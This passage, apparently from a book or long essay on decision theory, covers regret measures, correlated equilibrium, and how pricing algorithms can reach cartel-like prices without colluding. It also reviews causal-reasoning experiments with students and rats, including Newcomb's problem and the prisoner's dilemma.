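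The theory covers more than the program does. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes several versions of Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail as problems that an agent faces repeatedly. It also states a theorem about when the best policy in the formal description is the best one in the original problem.

An informal argument suggests how worst-case reasoning could help with XOR blackmail. Suppose the homeowner considers two incomplete hypotheses. The first is that one house in a hundred has termites whatever she does, which guarantees her an average loss of at most $10,000 if she never pays. The second is that there are never termites when she receives a letter and pays. Every letter she has answered with a payment fits this hypothesis, but it leaves open how often letters come and what happens when none does. In the worst case, she gets no letters and has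 termites every time, which costs her $1,000,000 a round. So the second hypothesis guarantees her much less than the first, even though her record can't refute it. An agent that acts on the best guarantee consistent with its record will refuse to pay, provided it was considering the first hypothesis from the start.

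## Proofs and simulations of players who take their rivals as given

In most repeated games, a player faces another learner rather than a predictor. The two choose at the same time, so neither can influence the other's move in the current round. But each adapts to earlier rounds, so a player's choice can change what its rival does later. The standard measures of how well a player has learned leave out these later reactions because they take the rival's moves as given.

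### External and internal regret

A player's external regret is how much more it would have averaged by taking the best single act in every round, if its rival's moves had stayed the same. Write *a*ₜ for the player's act in round *t* and *s*ₜ for the rival's move. Over *T* rounds, external regret is the largest value, over all acts *k*, of

(1/T) · Σ [U(k, sₜ) − U(aₜ, sₜ)]

Internal regret concerns the replacement of one particular act by another. If the player had taken *k* in every round in which it took *j*, and nothing else had changed, its average payoff would have risen by

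(1/T) · Σ [U(k, sₜ) − U(j, sₜ)]

where the sum runs only over the rounds in which it took *j*.

Suppose the man in Death in Damascus has played 200 rounds, 100 in Damascus and 100 in Aleppo, and Death was in his city 90% of the time in each. He survived 20 rounds. Death also spent 100 rounds in each city, so the man would have survived 100 rounds by always staying in Damascus, if Death's movements had been the same. External regret compares these two totals. Internal regret compares outcomes only over the rounds in which he chose a particular city. In his 100 Damascus rounds, he survived 10 and would have survived 90 by going to Aleppo instead, again with Death's movements unchanged.

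The internal comparison uses the correlation between his choices and Death's, because it looks only at rounds in which he made a given choice. In the notation of the earlier sections, internal regret equals

P(j) · Σ P(s | j) · [U(k, s) − U(j, s)]

The probabilities P(s | j) come from a single row of the record, as they do in the evidential expectation of *j*. But the player also uses them to weight the payoffs of *k*, where an evidential agent would use P(s | k). The player treats its act as evidence of what the rival was doing, then assumes that the rival would have done the same whatever the player did. This is the ratifiability test applied to a record. For the rounds in which the man stayed, the test gives Aleppo a value of 9, although going to Aleppo has paid him 1 on average.

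The same calculation favours two-boxing in the 200 rounds of Newcomb's problem. The player has internal regret for one-boxing, however much he won by it, because he left $1,000 behind each time.

### Correlated equilibrium

When every player's internal regret goes to zero, their play approaches what the game theorist Robert Aumann in 1974 called a correlated equilibrium. The idea can be explained with an imaginary referee who draws a combination of moves at random and privately tells each player which move to make. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what the instruction reveals about the others' moves and assuming the others obey.

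Two drivers meeting at a crossroads are a simple example. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the driver who chooses the row.

| | Rival waits | Rival drives |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Drive | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A signal has three equally likely outcomes: both drivers are told to wait, only the first is told to drive, or only the second is told to drive. A driver told to wait knows that the rival is equally likely to wait or drive, and so expects 4 from waiting and 3.5 from driving. A driver told to drive knows that the rival will wait, and so expects 7 from driving and 6 from waiting. Both obey, and each averages 5. If they ignored what their instructions revealed about the rival, each would put the chance that the rival waits at two thirds in every round. Waiting and driving would then both be worth 4.67, so the drivers would have no reason to obey.

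Players who hold their rivals' moves fixed can still benefit from correlation, but only in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner always does better by confessing than by staying silent, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to confess.

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that players can learn correlated equilibria without a referee. Each player forecasts the other's move and chooses the best act against that forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, which means, for example, that the rival makes a move in about 70% of the rounds in which the player gives it a 70% chance. If both players also break ties by a fixed rule, the frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. Conversely, in almost every game, every correlated equilibrium can be reached by some pair of calibrated forecasting rules.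 Foster and Vohra also describe a randomised forecasting method that stays calibrated whatever the rival does.

The condition on ties matters because calibrated forecasts can still miss a correlation. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both always forecast heads with probability 50%, and both break the tie by playing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Their forecasts are calibrated, but the coins match every time. The loser could predict her rival's move exactly from her own, but she loses every round because her forecasts don't depend on her own move. Her internal regret is large because playing tails whenever she played heads would have won all those rounds, and likewise for playing heads whenever she played tails.

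Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, give a method that needs no forecasts. After each round, a player calculates its internal regret for the act it has just taken. It switches to another act with a probability proportional to that regret, and otherwise repeats the same act. If everyone plays this way, the frequencies of joint moves almost surely approach the set of correlated equilibria, though not necessarily a single equilibrium. The paper also shows, more generally, that play approaches this set if and only if all the players' internal regrets go to zero.

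The chance that a player repeats its previous choice is essential. Suppose two players want to choose the same side of the road but start on different sides. If both always switched when switching looked better, they would switch at the same time and never end up on the same side.

These players all react to a history that they observe, so the history can serve as the common cause of their moves without any signal to coordinate them. Hart and Mas-Colell also have a version of the method that sends a player's regrets to zero however the others behave, as long as the players' draws within a round are independent given the history. A predictor that foresees the draw violates this condition. If Death foresees the man's coin tosses, the man's internal regret stays high however he plays, because whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo, the other keeps looking better in those rounds.

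In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell extend the result to players who see only their own acts and payoffs. Such a player can't see what payoff *k* would have given in the rounds when it took *j*, so it estimates this from the rounds when it took *k*, correcting for how likely it was to take each act at the time.

Another construction, due to Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, builds a learner with low internal regret out of learners that have only low external regret. With two acts, the player runs two such learners, one for each act. If the first recommends act 1 with probability *x* and the second recommends it with probability *y*, the player takes act 1 with probability

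w = y / (1 − x + y)

For example, if *x* is 0.4 and *y* is 0.2, *w* is 0.25. The first learner receives a quarter of the feedback and the second three quarters, so each is responsible for the rounds that belong to its act. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) applies the construction to a choice in which act 2 always has a slightly higher payoff. With three common learning algorithms, the probability of act 1 never rises. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a learner would gradually stop staying silent, because confession always has a higher payoff against the rival's actual move.

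### Counting the rival's reactions

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that regret loses much of its meaning when the rival reacts to what the player does. External regret compares the player's results with what different acts would have earned if the rival had still reacted to the original ones, a situation no player could ever be in.

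Suppose a prisoner plays 100 rounds against a rival who stays silent in the first round and then copies her previous move. If she always confesses, she goes free in the first round and gets five years in each of the other 99, a total of 495. If his moves were held fixed, always staying silent would have given her one year in the first round and eight in each of the rest, a total of 793, so her external regret is zero. But if she had actually stayed silent throughout, he would have too, and she would have served 100 years.

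Arora and colleagues define policy regret to capture this loss. Let fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the player's loss in round *t*, which may depend on everything it has done so far. Its policy regret is

Σ fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − minₖ Σ fₜ(k, …, k)

so the comparison is with what would have happened if the player had taken the same act from the start and the rival had reacted to that. The prisoner's policy regret is 395 years.

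A learner can even lower its external regret by making the alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues imagine a player who finds an action that always causes the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player does then. If the player keeps repeating that action, every alternative does just as badly against the rival's actual moves, so external regret stops growing even though the player has learned nothing useful.

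No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every rival. To prove this, Arora and colleagues consider a rival who looks only at the player's first act. If the player starts with a particular act *y*, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does then. Otherwise it loses nothing. A player that starts with *y* with probability *p* therefore expects to lose about *p* per round, but it would have lost nothing by taking any other act from the start.

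A player can achieve low policy regret against a rival who remembers only a limited number of rounds by repeating one act for a whole batch of rounds and giving its learning algorithm only the average result. In the prisoner's dilemma with batches of ten, silence averages 1.7 years in prison per round after a batch of confessions and one year after a batch of silence. Confession averages 4.5 years after a batch of silence and five after a batch of confessions. Each average mostly reflects how the rival responds after seeing the new act, so the learner comes to prefer silence.

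Arora and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of acts to choose from, total policy regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to a constant that increases with the length of the rival's memory. Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Its bound falls by a factor of ten when the number of rounds increases a thousandfold.

The prisoner who always stays silent has no policy regret but an external regret of one year per round, because confessing would have freed her in each round if her rival had stayed silent anyway. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret guarantees low external regret, and in this game it does not.

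A causal agent can accept all of this, because the rival's later moves are ordinary effects of the agent's earlier ones. If the agent knows how the rival reacts, it will stay silent until the last rounds. But policy regret doesn't cover every predictor. In Arora and colleagues' model, losses depend on the actions the player has taken, which fits a predictor that studies past behaviour but not one that reads the agent's policy from its source code.

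### Two sellers who leave each other out

A seller who forgets that it has a rival can make the opposite mistake and take a correlation for its own influence. Suppose two sellers have zero costs, and each sells

10 − 2p + r

units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. If a seller knows this and takes *r* as given, its best price is (10 + r)/4. Each seller's price is best against the other's when both charge 10/3, or about 3.33, and each then earns 22.2. If they agreed to charge the same price, each would sell 10 − p units. They would charge 5 and earn 25 each.

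Now suppose that each seller records only its own prices and sales, and that the two prices have always moved together. Whenever a seller raised its price by 1, it lost two sales because of its own increase and gained one because of its rival's. Its recorded sales fit the formula 10 − p exactly, so it charges 5. Both sellers end up charging what a cartel would, though neither has considered the other.

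The formula correctly forecasts a seller's sales at price *p*, provided the two sellers' prices keep moving together. An evidential agent that knew about the rival could use it too. But the seller mistakenly reads the formula as the effect of its own price. A single price cut that the rival didn't match would reveal the error. If the seller cut its price to 3.75 while its rival stayed at 5, it would expect to sell 6.25 units but would actually sell 7.5, and its profit would rise to 28.1.

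The prices needn't be perfectly correlated. Suppose they vary around the same average by the same amount, with correlation ρ. When a seller raises its price by 1, its rival's price is ρ higher on average, so the seller estimates that it loses 2 − ρ sales. If both sellers keep moving their average price to the one they estimate is best, both averages settle at 10/(3 − ρ).

| Correlation between prices | Demand that each seller estimates | Price | Profit of each |
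|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.33 − 2p | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 12 − 1.5p | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 10 − p | 5 | 25 |

If the sellers' price changes are uncorrelated, a seller that leaves out its rival still estimates the effect of its own price correctly. The rival's average price becomes part of the constant in the seller's formula, and both sellers reach the ordinary equilibrium. Leaving out the rival raises prices only if the sellers' price changes coincide.

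A wrong estimate can also persist because nobody tests it. If both sellers believe the middle formula and always charge 4, each sells six units, as the formula predicts. They have no reason to try another price, so they never find out that the formula is wrong.

*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) analyses two sellers of this kind mathematically. Each repeatedly estimates demand as a function of its own price, using only its own past prices and sales, and then sets a new price. Depending on what the sellers know in advance and how they estimate the rest, their prices can converge to the ordinary equilibrium or to the cooperative price. In other situations, they can end up at many different prices, depending on where they started, and some of these leave both sellers better off than the equilibrium would.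 Even if a price would persist once reached, though, the sellers may be unlikely to reach it.

### Experiments that fall into step

The worked example assumed the correlation, but in the simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021), pricing programs produce one themselves. Two sellers with zero costs choose among 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00. Demand for each is 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r, where p is the seller's own price and r is its rival's. The equilibrium price is $0.40. The price that maximises joint profit is $0.80, at which each seller earns a third more than at equilibrium. The programs are given none of this information and receive only their own profits, with random noise added.

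Each seller uses an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). For each price, the algorithm takes the average profit so far and adds a bonus that is larger the less often it has tried that price. It then charges the price with the highest total. For a lone seller, the algorithm is certain to find the best price eventually. Hansen and colleagues ran the algorithm for two million periods and looked at the last thousand. They varied the noise so that the signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0.1 to 10.

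Long-run prices were statistically indistinguishable from the equilibrium price of $0.40 when there was a lot of noise, and from the cartel price of $0.80 when there was very little. As the noise fell, the share of simulations in which the two players' prices ended within a cent of each other rose from 3% to 69%. The results were similar with ten million periods, a different demand formula and another algorithm of the same type.

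UCB chooses its experiments at random only to break ties, so two copies that have seen similar profits will try similar prices at similar times, much as two prisoners who reason alike make the same choice. Noise gives the copies different histories, and their experiments become less similar. Hansen and colleagues say that correlated experiments bias a seller's estimate of price sensitivity upwards. The true effect of a higher price on sales is negative, so an upward bias makes customers look *less* sensitive to price than they are, as in the worked example.

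Two further simulations support this explanation. When both sellers instead used an ε-greedy rule that explored 1% of the time, prices stayed at the equilibrium level whatever the noise. When one seller used UCB and the other instantly matched its price, prices reached the cartel level whatever the noise. Here the UCB seller's price did determine its rival's, so the seller wasn't mistaken about its influence.

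In their online appendix, Hansen and colleagues trace the bias to the seller's inability to tell the effect of its rival's price from random error in demand, the same mistake as in the worked example. They also point out that firms may jointly benefit from choosing software that leaves out the competition, which they call being "willfully misspecified".

### Coupling without shared experiments

Correlated experiments aren't always necessary. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied learners that explore independently and at random. Their first game is a prisoner's dilemma about money. Two players have $2 each and may invest it in a shared pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. With *g* at 1.8, the payoffs are:

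| | Rival invests | Rival keeps the $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Keep the $2 | $3.80 | $2.00 |

Keeping the money always earns $0.20 more than investing it. Yet when *g* was high, two ε-greedy value learners that explored in one round out of ten invested most of the time, with occasional spells in which both kept their money.

The cycle begins with both learners investing. Each occasionally keeps its money as an experiment and does slightly better, so its estimate for keeping the money slowly rises. When that estimate overtakes the one for investing, the learner stops investing. Its rival, now investing alone, does badly and soon stops too. With neither investing, keeping the money pays much less, and both learners' estimates for it fall quickly. But their estimates for investing still reflect the rounds in which both invested, because they rarely try investing during this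 phase and neither spends long enough investing alone to learn how badly that pays. Investing soon looks better again, and both return to it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". They approximate the learners with a smooth system of equations and assume that both start with the same estimates. A cooperative resting point then exists only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

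For *g* = 1.8, the threshold is two thirds, far above the exploration rates programmers normally use. At the resting point, the learners cooperate at least half the time. Learners who explore more than the threshold always end up never preferring to invest, and those who explore less can still end up that way if they start with unfavourable estimates.

The cooperation disappears if each learner updates its estimates for both acts after every round, calculating the payoff the other act would have given against the rival's actual move. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such a learner always learns the dominant act in any game where every player has one, provided all players keep exploring. Updating every estimate at the same speed is enough for this result, because no estimate is then left over from a time when the rival behaved differently.

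They apply the result to two firms that charge either $0.50 or $2. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, total demand is 3 minus the lower price, and firms with equal prices split the sales. Each firm earns $1 if both charge $2 and about $0.63 if both charge $0.50. A firm that undercuts its rival earns $1.25 and leaves the rival with nothing. Learners that update only the price they charged can settle at either level, depending on their initial estimates. Learners that also calculate the profit from the other price always settle at $0.50. Their calculation is correct for each round, since a secret price cut would have earned more, but it leaves out that the rival later responds by cutting its price too.

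The learners at $0.50 compare their options with the rival's move held fixed, as the causal agent does at the moment of choice. The learners at $2 do better by using averages from rounds in which both charged $2. They would keep the same estimates if a rival's high price were unrelated to theirs, so their success doesn't show that they have learned that the prices are correlated.

Hansen and colleagues' ε-greedy sellers also explored independently, but they ended up at the equilibrium price. Unlike Banchio and Mantegazza's learners, which chose between two acts and gave more weight to recent payoffs, these sellers chose among 91 prices and averaged all past profits. Either difference could affect the outcome, so independent exploration alone doesn't determine whether prices rise.

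The later *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to study how far coupling extends to learners with unequal exploration rates, a case for which Banchio and Mantegazza have no formula. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) objects that smooth equations average away the randomness and so can't explain the irregular cycles seen in simulations. Banchio and Mantegazza interpret their resting point as the limit of those cycles, and their formula for the time spent cooperating comes close to the simulated figures. They also find that the equations become chaotic when the learners start with different estimates, though the long-run averages are similar.

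### What market data can show

Hansen and colleagues re-analysed prices from Amazon and argue that the correlations between sellers are consistent with their simulations. They also cite a 2016 study of best-selling products there, in which Chen and colleagues estimated that only 2.4% of sellers used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. Programs that ignore rivals may therefore be common. But prices also move together when sellers face the same costs or changes in demand, or when one copies another, so the correlation alone doesn't show that any seller has mistaken its rival's effect for its own.

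A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which Banchio and Mantegazza cite, raises a similar problem. Such data can show whether profit margins changed after stations adopted pricing software, and whether the change depended on a nearby competitor adopting it too, but not what the software had learned. Stations display their prices at the roadside, so a program could easily include its rival's price in its model.

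High margins could then have a more familiar cause. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues describe the standard economic intuition that prices rise above the competitive level either because sellers threaten to punish price cuts or because one of them fails to maximise its profit. Sellers that ignore their rivals fail to maximise profit, while a program that watches its competitor might have learned to punish price cuts. Banchio and Mantegazza warn that coupling produces outcomes that look the same as those of a cartel that keeps prices up by punishment but can't observe its members perfectly.

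To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the program's own estimate of demand as well as the prices it set. They could then vary one station's price at random and compare the results with that estimate. In the worked example, the program would expect to lose one sale for each unit increase in price, but it would actually lose two in the trial. The price changes would have to be brief, because a competitor that matched them would restore the correlation the trial was meant to remove.

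## Experiments on people and rats

A causal agent learns a correlation by observation, then ignores it when comparing its options. Programs that only average past rewards can't do this, because they have no estimate for an act they have never tried. Psychologists have tested whether people and rats can do it. They usually let their subjects observe events that share a common cause, then ask them what they expect when someone deliberately causes one of those events, or infer it from their behavior.

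### Predicting what an injection will do

In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) gave students at the University of Göttingen booklets about an illness in chimpanzees. In one experiment, 48 students read about three substances in the blood, called sonin, pixin and xanthan. Half read that pixin causes the other two, and half read that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. Both groups then studied the same 20 cases, in which xanthan was high in eight of the ten chimpanzees with high sonin and in two of the ten with normal sonin.

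The booklet then described 20 new chimpanzees and asked how many would have high xanthan. In some questions, a doctor had examined the animals and found that their sonin was high, or that it was normal. In others, the doctor had raised or lowered it himself. These were the average answers, with the correct ones in brackets:

| | Sonin found high | Sonin found normal | Sonin raised | Sonin lowered |
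|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixin causes both | 14.8 (16) | 3.3 (4) | 9.0 (10) | 6.3 (10) |
| Sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan | 13.7 (16) | 3.1 (4) | 14.0 (16) | 3.1 (4) |

The two groups had the same record and gave similar answers about animals that the doctor had only examined. Neither group had ever seen him raise sonin, and they disagreed about what would happen if he did because they had different causal graphs. The top row has the structure of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the agent's disposition. Pixin corresponds to the disposition, sonin to the choice and xanthan to the contents of the box. The bottom row resembles the open game, in which the other player waits for the agent's announcement.

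The students in the top row didn't discount the correlation completely. Their answers for high and normal sonin differed by 11.5 animals when the doctor had only looked, and by 2.75 when he had intervened, although the second difference should have been zero. In the other common-cause conditions that Waldmann and Hagmayer tested, between 0% and about 27% of the observed difference remained after an intervention.

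Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that some students answered the intervention questions as if they were about observations. Lowering a substance also confused people, and a few students in another experiment said that pushing one substance below its normal level might push another below its normal level too. Individual answers varied widely, so we can't tell from the averages whether most students partly discounted the correlation, or most discounted it fully and a minority ignored the difference between intervening and observing.

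A first experiment, with 50 students, used a cleaner record, in which ten of the 20 chimpanzees had high levels of all five substances and the other ten had normal levels of all five. When the graph implied that histamine had no effect on sonin, the students expected, on average, that 17.4 of 20 animals with high histamine would have high sonin, but only 8.5 of 20 if a doctor had raised their histamine. The correct answers were 20 and 10. Students who copied a frequency from the record would have answered 20 to both questions.

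To answer the intervention question correctly, a student needs the plain probability of the common cause, just as the causal agent needs the plain probability of a full box. A student might have guessed 50% without looking at the cases, so Waldmann and Hagmayer told 32 other students about a bacterium that gives dogs both stomach trouble and antibodies. Half saw a record in which 16 of 20 dogs had the bacterium, and the other half saw one in which 4 of 20 did. When asked about 20 dogs that had been given stomach trouble artificially, the first group expected 13.3 to have antibodies and the second group expected 8.3. The correct answers were 15 and 5, so the students used the record, but not accurately.

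A final experiment, also with 32 students, varied how strongly the bacterium caused each symptom. The students' predictions for interventions changed in the right direction, but the difference was statistically significant only on a more lenient, one-tailed test.

In all four experiments the students could look at the list of cases while they answered, which may have turned the task into a reasoning puzzle. The Göttingen researchers later showed people the cases one at a time, with events appearing in an order that conflicted with their causal order. People could still correctly predict the effects of actions they had never seen.

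The students also received their causal graph from the booklet. Waldmann and Hagmayer consider this realistic, because people nearly always have some idea of what could cause what, if only from the order of events. But an agent that starts with a record and no graph has a harder task. According to Waldmann and Hagmayer, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2003 that people who only watched events had some success working out the structure behind them, and that people who could intervene did somewhat better but were still far from ideal. Mistaken graphs are common enough that economists have begun to study their consequences, and *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) surveys this work.

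### Do people see their own choices as interventions?

A doctor who injects a chimpanzee is plainly intervening, but it matters more here whether people think of their own decisions as interventions, because a causal decision-maker treats its own choice as one. *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (Sloman and Hagmayer, 2006) proposes that someone making a deliberate decision imagines intervening in a simplified causal model and doesn't treat the imagined act as a sign of its usual causes.

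Hagmayer and Sloman tested the proposal in four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. In the first two, people based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario rather than on the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. For example, people who take vitamins might be healthier because vitamins improve health, or because health-conscious people both take vitamins and exercise more. Only the first explanation gives you a reason to start taking them. In the other two, people treated a choice much as they treated an intervention.

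These results fit causal decision theory, but an evidential agent might behave the same way. If the statistics describe other people, a participant can reasonably think they don't apply to her. She is deciding because of what she has just read about the vitamins, so her choice may be weak evidence of how health-conscious she is. Sjölander made a similar point about records of people who acted on impulse. To separate the two theories, an experiment would need participants who believe that the common cause also governs the choice they are about to make, as an agent facing a reliable predictor believes.

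Saito and Shimazaki, in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, take Hagmayer and Sloman's theory to imply that inferences from a choice depend only on the structure of the causal model, not on base rates or the strength of the causes. If that is right, people would reason about their own choices more crudely than the Göttingen students reasoned about sick dogs. They also could not do the causal calculation properly, because it needs the base rate.

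### Rats that sound the tone themselves

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, concluded that rats can also predict the outcomes of interventions after learning only by observation. They trained the rats on an equivalent of the barometer example. A light came on for ten seconds, followed sometimes by a tone and sometimes by sugar water in a feeder. If a rat thinks the light causes both, hearing the tone should make it suspect that the light has just been on and that there may be food.

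Some rats then got a lever that sounded the tone when pressed. For each of them, a second rat in a neighbouring chamber heard the tone at the same moments, but its own lever did nothing. A rat that reasons causally should search for food less when it has made the tone itself. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare this with ringing your own doorbell, after which the chime is no longer good evidence of a visitor.

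*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) describes the procedure. Thirty-two rats trained for six days, and the analysis covered 23 of them after equipment failures and the exclusion of poor learners. As a control, the rats also learned that a noise always came together with food. Each rat produced one of the sounds in one test and only heard the other sound in another test.

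Rats put their noses into the feeder less often during the tone if they had produced it themselves (p < 0.05). Whether they had produced the noise made no detectable difference. This is what one would expect if the rats discounted the tone as a sign of the light when they had produced it, but still treated the noise as a direct signal of food.

A second experiment, with 40 rats, compared common-cause training with training on a causal chain, in which the tone preceded the light and the light preceded food. In a chain, a tone that the rat produces should signal food as well as one it doesn't produce. Between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, rats with common-cause training searched for food less if they had produced the tone (p < 0.01), but rats with chain training didn't.

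The timing weakens this result. In the common-cause training, the tone and the food each came immediately after the light, so a rat that combined the two should have expected food during the tone. But the effect of producing the tone did not differ detectably between the two kinds of training during that time. The later period was the right one to measure for the chain rats, because their food was due about then. Blaisdell and colleagues had also expected chain rats that merely heard the tone to search as much as common-cause rats that merely heard it, but the chain rats searched less. However, a further experiment confirmed that, in the later period, rats with the chain training searched more than rats that had also learned that the light preceded food but had never had the tone paired with the light.

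### Busy paws or discounted evidence?

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, offer a simpler explanation, which they call response competition. A rat that has just pressed a lever is at the lever and can't easily search the feeder while it keeps pressing. According to Bowers and Timberlake, Dwyer and colleagues reproduced the main result and also found that, while the tone was on, the rats that had produced it pressed the lever far more than the others.

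Blaisdell and colleagues had foreseen the objection and gave two replies. The first is that rats pressed the lever about equally often whether or not pressing produced the tone, with means of 21 and 19 presses. This doesn't help much, because the totals can match even if the presses come at different times. A rat whose press produces the tone is always at the lever when the tone starts, while a rat whose presses don't produce it usually isn't.

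The results with the noise are a better reply to the critics. Rats that produced the noise were also at the lever, and they still searched the feeder as much as their neighbours. To keep their explanation, the critics would also have to assume that a sound heard 24 times together with food draws a rat away from the lever, while a sound connected with food only through the light doesn't. That is possible.

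Bowers and Timberlake repeated the common-cause test with 20 rats, ten in each group. They recorded lever contact, feeder visits and movement along the back wall in two-second periods. The two explanations predict different patterns over time. If rats discount the tone, they should search less throughout but at the usual times. If the lever gets in the way, they should search as much but later. The main effect appeared again, but Bowers and Timberlake report that the detailed behaviour fitted neither explanation.

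They propose a third explanation, that a hungry rat grabs a lever much as it would grab a cricket. A rat that has just pressed the lever would then be at a peak of feeding motivation, and a sound at that moment would affect it differently. They add that the abstract prediction of the causal calculation still holds, even if nothing in the rat's head resembles a causal graph. But their experiment had no noise condition and no chain condition, so they couldn't test whether the effect depends on what the rats had learned about causes.

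Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, returned to the comparison that could settle this question, between common-cause and chain training. Dwyer and Waldmann, from opposing camps, have since written together. They agree that the significance of the rat studies depends on ruling out simpler mechanisms, and they list the 2012 paper among the work that challenges the causal interpretation.

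Even if Blaisdell and colleagues are right, the 2006 study has another limitation. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) point out in a separate paper that the lever press in that study was no different from any other possible cause of the tone. If a rat had learned that a buzzer also sets off the tone, it should discount the tone after hearing the buzzer, even though it had done nothing itself. So the experiment can show that a rat discounts one cause of a tone after noticing another, but not that it cuts the link between its own act and the causes of that act. To test that, the experimenters would have had to give the rats a reason to connect their pressing with the light, and they never did.

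### Acts performed as signs

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked 38 students to hold an arm in painfully cold water for as long as they could bear, then to exercise and do it again. Between the two trials, they told the students that people have one of two types of heart, that one type went with a longer life, and that the type affected how well people tolerated cold after exercise. They told some students that the long-lived type increased tolerance and the others that it reduced tolerance.

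Holding an arm in water for longer doesn't change anyone's heart, so a causal agent would ignore this information. Yet 27 of the 38 students changed their times in the direction that indicated a long life. Only nine said they had tried to. Most of those who denied trying concluded they had the long-lived type of heart, but most of those who admitted it did not.

In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Tversky had eighty students play a series of computer games for money, with a different opponent each time. Several of the games were prisoner's dilemmas. In a typical dilemma, both players got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both competed. If only one competed, that player got 85 and the other got 25. Sometimes the computer revealed the opponent's move before the student chose.

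| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had competed | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the opponent's move | 37% |

If students treated the opponent's move as fixed, their rate of cooperation when they didn't know that move should have been between 3% and 16%. An evidential agent could produce the pattern in the table. Once it knows the opponent's move, its own choice is no evidence about that move, so it competes. When it doesn't know the move, it cooperates if it is more than about 57% confident that the opponent will choose as it does.

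Shafir and Tversky suggested that people sometimes act as if they believed they could influence their opponents, and called this quasi-magical thinking. They did not think the students really believed it. A student may also have thought about what was best for both players until she learned what the other had done. That would explain the figures even if students made no use of correlations.

They also gave 40 students a computerised Newcomb's problem. A program had supposedly analysed each student's earlier choices and predicted whether the student would take one box or two, and it had been right about most previous participants. About two-thirds of the students (65%) took one box, much like Gardner's readers. But some may have suspected that the computer would fill the box after they chose, in which case they could have taken one box for ordinary causal reasons.

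### What decides which pattern appears

Telling people about the causal structure isn't enough to make them discount a correlation. The students with their arms in cold water knew that the heart caused their tolerance of the cold, just as the Göttingen students knew that pixin caused the sonin. The two tasks differ in how easy it is to overlook an intervention. People can easily tell a doctor's injection from a natural rise in sonin, but a student who keeps her arm in the water a few seconds longer can tell herself that the cold bothers her less.

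The students' conclusions support this. Those who recognised that they had tried to change their times mostly stopped treating the result as evidence about their hearts, as Hagmayer and Sloman's account predicts for a deliberate choice. The rest treated it as something they had observed about themselves. Hagmayer and Sloman discuss this kind of self-deception as an example of faulty causal inference. The students also had a motive to make the faulty inference, because it let them expect a long life, whereas no one had a stake in how many chimpanzees had high xanthan.

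That explanation doesn't carry over to the games, because Shafir and Tversky's students knew that they were choosing. Their choices depended on whether they knew the other player's move. The instructions also described no mechanism linking the two players, so each student had to imagine one, and some may have imagined that cooperating makes others more cooperative. None of these studies varied the mechanism, the uncertainty and the visibility of the choice together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

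The experiment with the Göttingen students does show that people can learn a correlation from a record, use it to predict, and mostly disregard it when they consider an intervention. This doesn't show that disregarding it is rational in Newcomb's problem, just as the fact that 65% took one box doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. Causal and evidential decision theorists also agree about the chimpanzees. A doctor who decides to inject every animal in a group does so without regard to their pixin levels, so raising their sonin is no evidence about those levels.

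Hardly any of these experiments let the subjects learn from their own choices. The Göttingen students studied other people's data, the rats had no lever during training, and the students in the cold-water experiment and the computerised Newcomb's problem relied on what the experimenters told them. *Intervening to learn about effects of one's actions* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2018) comes closer, because it tested whether rats learn something different about a signal if they produce it themselves by touching a lever. The effect appeared only in how much the rats moved around, not in the usual measures of goal-directed behaviour, so it is hard to interpret.

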